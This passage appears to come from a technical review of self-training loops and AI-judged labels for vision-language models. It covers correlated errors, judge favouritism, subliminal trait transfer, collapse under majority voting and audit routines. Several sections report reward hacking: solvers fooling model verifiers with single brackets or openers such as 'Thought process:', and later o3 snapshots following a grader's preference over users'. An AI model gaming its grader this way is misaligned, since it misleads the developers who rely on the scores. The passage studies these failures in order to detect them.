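| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The verifier is 80% accurate in every row, so its benchmark score doesn't show how many of the model's errors it can catch. Error consistency also counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one is "two" and the other is "three". Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

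In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, against 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 to 7 percentage points, and so did models with the same architecture. But accurate models also tended to share errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, even when comparing each model only with those from other developers.

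Both studies used multiple-choice questions in text, so they do not measure how often two models make the same mistake about an image. But in one of Kim and colleagues' pairs, a vision-language Llama model and a text-only one gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which suggests that adding image input leaves most of a language model's errors in place.

### Does a different model help?

A model's visual errors often repeat from one run to the next. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six models a path-following task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they produced the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Checking a model's answer by asking the same model again will therefore miss many errors.

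*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) compared how often a second run of GPT-6.1 and a cheaper model flagged GPT-6.1's misses on a task that requires clicking the right part of a screen. The cheaper model flagged 61% of the misses, while the second run flagged 17%. The cheaper model flagged more items overall, which accounts for some of the difference.

A self-contained pipeline can sometimes get a similar benefit by asking for the same fact in another form. In one image of 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly, then gave counts that added up to 188. Shi and colleagues found that the lists were exact for 20 of 50 such scenes, but the stated counts were wrong in 19 of those 20. Having a program count the items in the list cut the counting error by 71% to 84% for the two models they tested. This helps only if the list is right, so the change was small on aerial images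 and documents, where the models left objects out.

Choosing a judge from another developer is a common precaution, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found little benefit from it. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

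For each of 15 models, a small classifier judged text claims from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both classifiers in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Suppose both models accept 30% of false claims. By the formula, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving the second model's rate to 15% reduces that share to 10.4%. A related model that is much better at the task can therefore be a better verifier than an unrelated model that is no better than the one in training.

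Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Differences between models are still valuable when one trains on the other's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger text models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models gained more when their errors overlapped less with the smaller models' errors. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. This doesn't prove that dissimilarity caused the gains. A sensible way to choose a labeller is to test the candidates on a few hundred questions with known answers from the intended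 task, and compare their accuracy and how much their errors overlap with those of the model being trained.

### Favouritism in judges

A judge can appear to favour similar models because it shares their errors. Without an answer key, it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate less accurate models for this reason. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, whose multiple-choice accuracy was 41%, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy was 51%. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it marked averaged 0.84, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

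In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve vision-language models each caption 4,500 images and score all the captions. With scores adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions did overall, all twelve models favoured their own captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook wood for beehives, mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there, and gave its own caption full marks.

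The bias also extended to related models. Models built on Qwen favoured each other in 9 of 12 combinations, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reuse some of its components or training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other. Combining five judges reduced the bias to a small fraction of GPT-4o's own and kept agreement with people about the same. Koyama and colleagues used standardised scores and tested only captions, so their results do not show how many training labels such a bias would change.

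Not every test finds the effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark for language models, checked whether its judges were lenient towards models from their own families and found no strong pattern, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. The effect probably depends a great deal on the task and the judge's instructions.

In a pipeline such as RLAIF-V, the trained model writes all the candidate answers, so the labeller cannot favour one model's answers over another's. It can still favour the answers closest to its own wording or mistakes, and training then moves the model towards them. This problem is strongest in a self-contained pipeline, where the same model writes and judges the answers. By the earlier estimate, the VQS checker accepted more than half of the parser's real mistakes.

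### Hidden traits

A model can also pass on a trait through data that have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in text models in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. A prompt tells the teacher model that it loves an animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
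3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. In the best setting with its standard prompt, the trained student mentioned them in 50.4%.

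#### Why a common start matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about models that share their starting weights. A simplified version takes one line. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared start by a small change Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs for some input respond to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, and

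$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers and the change concerns wolves. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, because its J then differs from the teacher's.

Transfer can also occur where the guarantee does not apply. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between models without a common start, though it was usually much weaker. They compared students with controls that had trained on numbers from a model without the trait. Most of the students were Pythia models, which are small open text models.

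| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Passing on a trait through token-by-token correction depended less on the teacher and student starting from the same model. The trait passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Screening the student's text for the animal's name is not enough with this method, because the teacher's probabilities can still favour the name at positions where the student wrote something else.

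#### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. It peaked with LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights that developers train in place of the full model) of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Using a different system prompt in the test also cut the wolf student's rate from 50.4% to 19.9%. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect can occur without adapters.

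Changing the data does not reliably remove the signal either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the replies destroyed it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, while OLMo students kept only 5% to 36%.

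Training a vision-language model on numbers alone can change how it represents images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained 56 students from Qwen3-VL-8B, and 53 of them came to represent unrelated images as slightly more like the thing their teacher favoured. When an image generator used a student whose teacher favoured cats to process its prompts, it drew cats more often. The increase was 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature."

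Much of this came from a roughly constant shift that the student applied to both words and image regions. That fits *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which explains the effect as the student learning a fixed direction that imitates the teacher's prompt.

The students mostly picked up their teacher's topic rather than its attitude. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, and students of a cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model.

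#### Traits in a judge's scores

A model can pass on traits to a student that never sees anything it writes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small text models on lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to favor one animal. The judge only scored each list, based on the probability it assigned to that list.

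The student's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 combinations of model, animal and format. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals by about 6%. Kim and Choi sampled students' answers in 12 combinations, and the animal named changed in only 2, a result that did not survive correction for multiple tests. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another family or was a larger model. A judge that favoured harsh answers also moved one student's description of itself towards harshness.

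These results suggest that the riskiest peer is another fine-tuned version of the same base model. A model of a different size from the same family has different weights, so the theorem doesn't apply, although weaker transfer is still possible. The experiments plant traits and usually test animal preferences, so they don't show how often ordinary labels carry a trait that matters.

A self-contained pipeline keeps out traits from other models. If an unchanged copy of the seed model labels the data, Δ is zero at the start, so there is no difference to pass on. But prompts and training can create differences between the roles. A judge prompted to prefer confident answers is no longer equivalent to the seed model. It also shares its weights with the solver, and transfer is strongest between models that share weights. The loop can also reinforce traits the seed model already has.

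### Terms of use, disputes and withdrawn models

Providers of commercial models often restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models, and open models can also have licence conditions. The terms change, so a developer needs to check and keep a copy of the version in force when the pipeline collects its labels.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs, a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that laboratories distil their own models. It also accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaching Anthropic's terms by generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

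In June 2026 Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations aim to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang's request for comment.

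By September the dispute had reached governments. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale also notes that conversations bought from third parties are harder to police than direct extraction. A developer who buys a ready-made dataset may therefore not know whose outputs are in it.

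ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026).

A self-contained pipeline does not need a provider's permission to label its data, but it still depends on the licence and history of its seed model. Many of the pipelines described earlier start from Alibaba's Qwen models. A pipeline with no outside labeller can therefore start from a model whose own training is in dispute, although the accusations do not show that these particular Qwen models learned from Claude.

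Hosted models can also change or disappear. Saved labels remain usable, but a pipeline that collects fresh answers every round also needs the labeller each time. If the provider updates it partway through, the later labels follow a different standard. For example, if an update makes the earlier verifier, whose labels were 87% accurate, accept 30% of wrong answers instead of 20%, its accuracy falls to 82%. The only visible change is that it accepts 66 of 100 answers instead of 62.

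Rerunning a fixed set of answers with known labels before each round would expose such a change. An open model with saved weights avoids the problem, whether it is the seed model or an outside labeller.

### Oversight

People can test an outside judge on known errors, replace it, and read the cases where it disagrees with the model being trained. If one model writes the questions, answers them, and judges the answers, it can repeat the same misreading at every step without causing a disagreement, so people have fewer signs of where to look.

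Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "there is more than one mug" and "there is at most one mug". If two models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check catches those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false claim. A self-contained loop can run this check on itself, but a model trained to be consistent will leave fewer contradictions to find.

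There is also a good case for the self-contained design, because every label comes from a known seed model, known images and known programs. A developer who saves each version can trace an error back to the round where it began. An outside judge behind a commercial interface is separate from the model being trained, but people may be unable to examine its weights or learn what it was trained on. If the weights are open, they can look for hidden traits directly. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student from the change in its weights, without seeing the training data.

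A self-contained loop can also have outside auditors. In VQS, for example, four other models reviewed the checker's decisions. Keeping the auditors' verdicts out of the training data also means the model gets no reward for learning which errors they miss. The audit's value depends on how much the auditors' errors differ from the model's.

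## Testing whether the training worked, and when to stop

The reward in a voting loop goes up whenever the model's answers agree more often, whether they are right or wrong. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward alone whether the loop is still helping. Finding out requires checking the model's answers against correct answers from outside the loop, during training and at the end.

### Label accuracy over several rounds

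Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a text-only loop for mathematics problems with the same design as VisPlay. In both loops the labels got worse every round:

| Round | VisPlay labels, marked by ChatGLM-Flash | R-Zero labels, marked by GPT-4o | R-Zero labels, marked by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 65% | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 61% | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | not measured | not measured | 42% |

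Other models, not people, made all of these estimates. For VisPlay, He and colleagues had the questioner from each round write questions about the same 200 images. Huang, Yu and colleagues drew 200 questions per round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By the third round, their second estimate, which used Gemini and a different sample, was 14 points lower than their first. The downward trend is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

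R-Zero and VisPlay both attribute the decline in label accuracy to harder questions. This explanation fits R-Zero fairly well, since the first-round solver's score fell 12 points, from 59% on the first set of questions to 47% on the third, while label accuracy fell 16 points. It fits VisPlay less well, because the seed model's score fell only from 39% to 36% while label accuracy fell 11 points. VisPlay's questioner may have generated questions that split the vote without being much harder, such as ambiguous ones.

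The solvers still improved. On VisPlay's first set of questions, the score rose from 39% for the seed model to 49% after three rounds. *RISE* suggests that a question can exercise useful visual reasoning even if its label is wrong. But without the supervisor that checks questions and labels, RISE's training became unstable in the later stages, so the errors seem to build up.

Label quality varies widely among other text-only loops. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority voting had fallen to only 35% by the fifth round. A counterfactual check on the answers also became less accurate, but remained much more accurate than voting. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the loop started from a small set of easy problems with correct labels, and the quality of its own labels rose over three rounds even as it moved on to harder problems.

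### When gains turn into collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a voting loop long enough to see it fail. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model, on existing mathematics problems without using the answers. At each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and received the usual reward for matching the majority. They trained a second copy using the correct answers and tested both copies on three sets of competition problems.

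On two of the three training sets, voting did about as well as correct labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, test accuracy with voting rose as fast as with correct labels at first. It then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and collapsed, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass over the data.

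As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose, and so did the model's distance from its starting point. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward, because the answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which the reasoning stayed correct but the final answer was wrong. After 846 steps of training by voting on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Every sample gave 0 as its final answer, so every sample earned full reward. With GRPO, equal rewards produce advantages of zero, so further voting can't move the model out of this state.

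He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards that a model can compute without labels, and tuned four settings for each. Nearly every combination improved the model and then made it worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

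The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because multiplying fewer probabilities gives a larger product. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with voting and with self-certainty, which rewards next-token predictions that are far from an even spread.

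They attribute this to all five rewards sharpening the model's existing preferences. In the mug example, one idealised update with β = 1 raised the majority answer from 60% to 80%. Two more would raise it to 92% and then 97%, whether or not that answer is right. Each real training update moves only part of the way. The calculation assumes that the majority answer never changes, which is realistic when the model draws many samples.

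He, Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident responses. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident. They chose six problems on which the model's most likely answer was wrong, and training on each one still led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on. This may explain why a training loop with many wrong labels can improve the model for a while.

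### What predicts a collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the timing of collapse depends mainly on whether the seed model is usually right when it is confident. They therefore test a seed model by counting the training steps before it collapses. This count predicts how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct labels, and measuring it takes less compute than a full training run.

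Whether training collapses also depends on the difficulty and number of the problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, where its votes agreed most. It went through three passes without the same collapse and performed about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with correct labels. On a set of only 30 problems, the model settled on one answer to each and then had nothing more to gain from the vote, so accuracy levelled off without collapsing. In a large set, the model keeps reaching problems on which its votes disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to remove that disagreement.

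Label accuracy is a weaker predictor. The table shows average mathematics scores from R-Zero at three model sizes, with label accuracy as estimated by Gemini:

| Model size | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Label accuracy in the best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 71% |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 55% |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 49% |

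The smallest model stopped improving when 71% of its labels were right, but the largest was still improving with 49% right. A rule such as "stop when label accuracy falls below 60%" would have stopped the largest model too early and the smallest too late. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety also contributes. When the same weights served as both questioner and solver, the 4B model's score peaked after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth.

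Changing where the labels come from can delay or prevent the decline. Shafayat and colleagues had the seed model vote once, before training, and kept those labels. Training was much more stable than when the labels were updated, and the scores were about as good. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question and a rephrased version of it. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the votes stayed stable with this method but dropped sharply with ordinary voting.

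#### Do loops with images collapse too?

Some models get worse when they train on their own outputs. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a small vision-language model that declined after training on its own majority answers, possibly because its samples were too similar for the vote to correct errors. The "unanswerable" replies in the VizWiz experiment are another example. Deng and colleagues warn that a loop can stall or collapse if the seed model lacks basic skills such as linking words to parts of an image.

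More often, published scores level off. Li and colleagues report that the 4B model in MM-Zero averaged 50.2 before the first round and 53.5, 52.8 and 53.4 after the next three, so all of the gain came in the first round. *RemoteZero* (2026), a loop for locating things in satellite images, improved from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth. It then began to level off, but improved further when its developers added data. In VQS, which computes its labels, the gains were still growing after three rounds.

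Many of these runs may be too short to show a collapse. MM-Zero's three rounds totaled 60 training steps for each role, while the voting loops on DAPO lasted 400 to 1,000 steps. But R-Zero's 4B model was already declining at step 60, so a short run isn't necessarily safe.

### When training exploits the verifier

An outside verifier avoids rewarding agreement for its own sake, but it still rewards any wrong answer it accepts, and the solver can learn to produce more of them. The risk is greatest on hard questions. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong and the verifier accepts one, the only answer rewarded is a wrong one.

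*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based programs with models as verifiers of mathematical answers. The models recognised more of the correct answers, but during training the solver learned to exploit them with outputs such as a single bracket or meaningless text. The reward kept rising while a separate check showed accuracy falling. Fine-tuning a verifier made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training, so a verifier's score on a fixed test is weak evidence of how well it will resist exploitation during training.

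*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the solver's answers shrank to openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Training the judge on examples of such openers, marked as wrong, made it much harder to fool, but this training does not protect against new tricks.

Programs can have similar gaps. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. This is true for the part of an answer that the tool checks. A proof checker checks the whole claim, but a program that adds up values from a chart record checks only the arithmetic. If the record always stops after 24 values, the solver can earn more reward by ignoring the rest of the chart. MM-Zero's coder exploited a similar gap when it printed answers inside its pictures.

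A more general concern is that a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested this on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each snapshot that the grader preferred one behaviour while users or developers preferred another. Later snapshots followed the grader's preference more often.

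This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen such a tendency in a capable model, though not that a small vision-language model would develop it in three rounds of self-training. It is still a good reason to keep at least one check out of training, since a model that has learned to score well with one grader may behave differently when a different check measures its work.

### Monitoring a loop

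The failures above suggest a routine for each round:

1. **Test the solver on a fixed set.** Before training, collect a few hundred questions from the intended use and have people answer them. Never train on them.
2. **Audit the new labels.** Draw a random sample from the round's training data, after all filters, and have people check the labels without seeing them first.
3. **Measure variety.** Record how many different answers the solver gives to each question, and how often it gives the same final answer to different questions. The second number would have exposed the model that answered 0 to everything. Track answer length and the mix of question types as well.
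4. **Run a verifier that plays no part in training.** Have it score the same kind of answers as the training verifier. If the training reward rises while this score falls, read the answers on which the two disagree.
5. **Save the model** and the round's data, so that it is possible to go back.

#### How many labels to check

If people check n labels and a share p of them are right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

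$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 200 labels at 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0283, or about 5.5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%.

Detecting a change between two rounds takes more labels, because both estimates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each round needs

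$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For VisPlay's fall from 72% to 61%, the result is 7.84 × 0.4395/0.0121, or about 285 labels per round. At a minute per label, labeling each round would take less than five hours. With 200 labels per round, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 65%. Detecting a fall from 72% to 67% would take more than 1,300 labels per round, so this kind of audit is useful mainly for finding large problems.

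The fixed test set is more sensitive because the questions stay the same. Suppose that between two rounds the solver loses 20 of 285 questions it used to get right and gains 8 it used to get wrong. The score falls by only 4.2 points, but a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This comparison uses only the questions whose results changed, so the developer should keep the result for each question as well as the average.

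#### A stopping rule

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and chose the training step at which the model scored highest on them. This step was also close to the best one for their other test sets, so a small labelled set can be enough to find the peak before a collapse.

Stopping training at the first drop in scores would be too strict. Excluding the yes/no hallucination test, VisPlay's 7B model averaged 36.0 before training and 37.9, 36.5 and 42.9 after the three rounds. A developer who stopped after the second round would have missed most of the gain. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting at least one across five independent tests is 23%.

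A reasonable rule is to stop after two rounds without a new best score on the fixed set, then return to the best saved model. Training should pause immediately if the same final answer spreads across unrelated questions, or if the training reward rises while the held-out verifier's score falls. A significant drop in label accuracy is a reason to check the questions and filters more closely, but R-Zero's results suggest that it is not enough on its own to end the run.

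The developer should write the rule down before training starts. Otherwise it is tempting to keep going until a good score appears.

### Testing the final result

A benchmark score can rise for reasons other than better labels, such as the choice of round. If a developer uses the fixed set to choose a round, the final test needs different questions. Suppose three rounds produce equally good models and each measured score has a random error of about one point. The best of the three scores will then be 0.85 points too high on average. The tables for VisPlay and MM-Zero highlight each model's best score during training, so the highlighted scores can be too high for the same reason.

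#### Formatting

Some gains come from answering in the expected form. Before training, VisPlay's 3B seed model scored 32.8 on the yes/no hallucination test, where guessing would score about 50. It scored 20.0 on MMMU, which He and colleagues describe as a four-choice test, so guessing would score about 25. A model that understands the questions should not score below guessing, so many of its answers were probably in a form the grading did not accept. Training may have fixed this without much improving the model's vision. A better prompt or a few correctly formatted examples might have done the same.

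#### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. These are the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
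| Required format only | 13.8 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from training with correct answers. The same rewards often failed with Llama and OLMo models. This is partly because Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well for it, and training with random rewards made it do this more often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also lists leakage of test problems into a model's earlier training as a possible source of such gains, and describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

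These results matter for the study by Shafayat and colleagues, which used the same seed model. Training on votes roughly doubled the model's test scores at the peak, but the study had no run with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the votes. The later collapse is easier to interpret because the copy trained with correct labels did not collapse.

The seed model's family also matters in other loops. R-Zero raised the average mathematics scores of two Qwen3 models by 5.1 and 7.4 points, but those of two Llama-based models by only 2.1 and 2.7. Heakl and colleagues also found smaller gains outside the Qwen family. If a method is tested on only one family, much of its success may be due to that family, although neither comparison shows that the Qwen gains are spurious.

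#### Teachers hidden in the seed model

Several recent vision-language loops start from Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai et al., 2025) describes a stage of the model's original training called strong-to-weak distillation. Smaller models first imitate a stronger teacher's responses, then write their own and learn from the teacher's token-by-token corrections. The stage uses only text, but the report states that it also improves reasoning about images.

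A loop that starts from a small model trained by a teacher can be self-contained by the strict definition and still benefit from that teacher. If the model learned a reasoning method from its teacher but rarely uses it, voting or a random reward may be enough to make it use the method more often. This improves the model for the user, but it doesn't show that a model without a teacher could have reached the same level. To report the result fairly, researchers would name the seed model's known teachers and, ideally, repeat the experiment on a seed model that never had one.

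#### Judges that are related to each other

The score can also rise because the training judge and the final grader make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The measured score is 66.5 + 6 = 72.5. A related judge then selects the training data, and the model learns to write wrong answers in a style that both the judge and the grader tend to accept. If the grader now accepts 60% of wrong answers, the score rises 12 points to 66.5 + 18 = 84.5, although the model still answers 70 questions correctly.

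The risk is greatest for captions and other open answers that the grader scores without a reference. In MM-Zero, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to grade Qwen3-VL models, but most of their benchmarks have reference answers, which leave a judge less room for favouritism. An unrelated grader helps, but the work on shared errors showed that models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. People should therefore mark a random sample of final answers from both the seed model and the trained one, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

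#### Unequal computation

The computing time spent on training could instead be used to answer questions with the seed model. In the comparison by Kaya and colleagues, TTRL raised scores little more than voting among 32 answers from the seed model did. TTRL took 75 times as long as answering the test questions once, while voting took 19 times as long. More computation did not always help, since letting the model reason for up to 10,000 tokens took 44 times as long and lowered the scores by 21%.

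Whether training is worth the compute depends on how often the developer will use the model. If TTRL uses 74 units of compute for training and 1 unit for each set of questions, while voting uses 19 units per set, the totals for n sets are 74 + n and 19n. TTRL therefore uses less compute in total from the fifth set onwards, provided that the gain carries over to new questions. A fair comparison should report the compute for training and the compute per answer separately.

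#### Controls for a fair comparison

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The seed model with the best available prompt and the same answer format | Gains from formatting |
| The same training with random rewards, and with a reward for format only | Gains that don't depend on the labels |
| The same questions with majority-vote labels, and with human labels | Crediting the verifier with gains that came from the questions |
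| The seed model with voting, at equal total computation | Gains that extra samples would have produced |
| A seed model from another family, with known teachers named | Gains that depend on one model's history |
| An unrelated grader, and human marking of a sample | Judges that share mistakes or preferences |
| Separate questions for choosing the round and for the final test | Picking a lucky round |
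| A search for test images and questions in the training data | Gains from leakage |
| Several training runs with different random seeds | Chance differences between runs |

If the budget covers only one extra training run, the random-reward run is probably the best choice. It uses the same questions, format and computation as the real run, so any gain both runs show can't come from the labels.

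## Choosing a design for chart questions, worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to make a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, better at answering questions about charts. The developer has 10,000 candidate questions, each with a chart, and no human labels. The choice of design depends mostly on how many wrong labels each method lets into training and on the resources needed to keep them out.

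### Voting, self-judging and programs

Applied to 10,000 questions, the rates from the human check of VQS by Heakl and colleagues give:

| Source of the labels | Labels kept | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9,200 | 7,029 | 2,171 |
| Self-judge | 9,080 | 7,464 | 1,616 |
| Programs with fact check | 7,600 | 7,174 | 426 |

The programs keep 1,600 fewer labels than the vote, but 145 more correct ones and only a fifth as many wrong ones. This is because the two filters remove different questions. The vote accepted any answer that appeared in more than 30% of the samples, so two matching answers out of five were enough. It therefore kept questions on which the model repeats the same mistake, and the fact check can remove those questions.

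These rates are only a rough guide to charts, because only 125 of the 500 questions were about charts. Other models rejected 8.3% of the chart values that the VQS checker had accepted. If all those rejections were right and the errors were independent, 16% of answers computed from two values would use at least one wrong value (1 − 0.917²). The programs would then produce about 1,200 wrong labels instead of 426. This estimate is pessimistic, because a small misreading often doesn't change the answer to a question like "Which is higher, 2018 or 2020?"

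The gain in the trained model is also uncertain, because none of the ten benchmarks in the VQS paper consists only of charts. The closest is InfoVQA, where the 8B model gained 1.9 points.

Someone also has to write the programs. Each one must skip values that the parser marked as illegible and list the values it used, so that the checker can verify them. If charts need 20 programs and each takes three hours to write and test, the work takes 60 hours, or $3,000 at $50 an hour. A coding model could shorten this, but a person should still check that each program answers its question.

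### A stronger model as labeller

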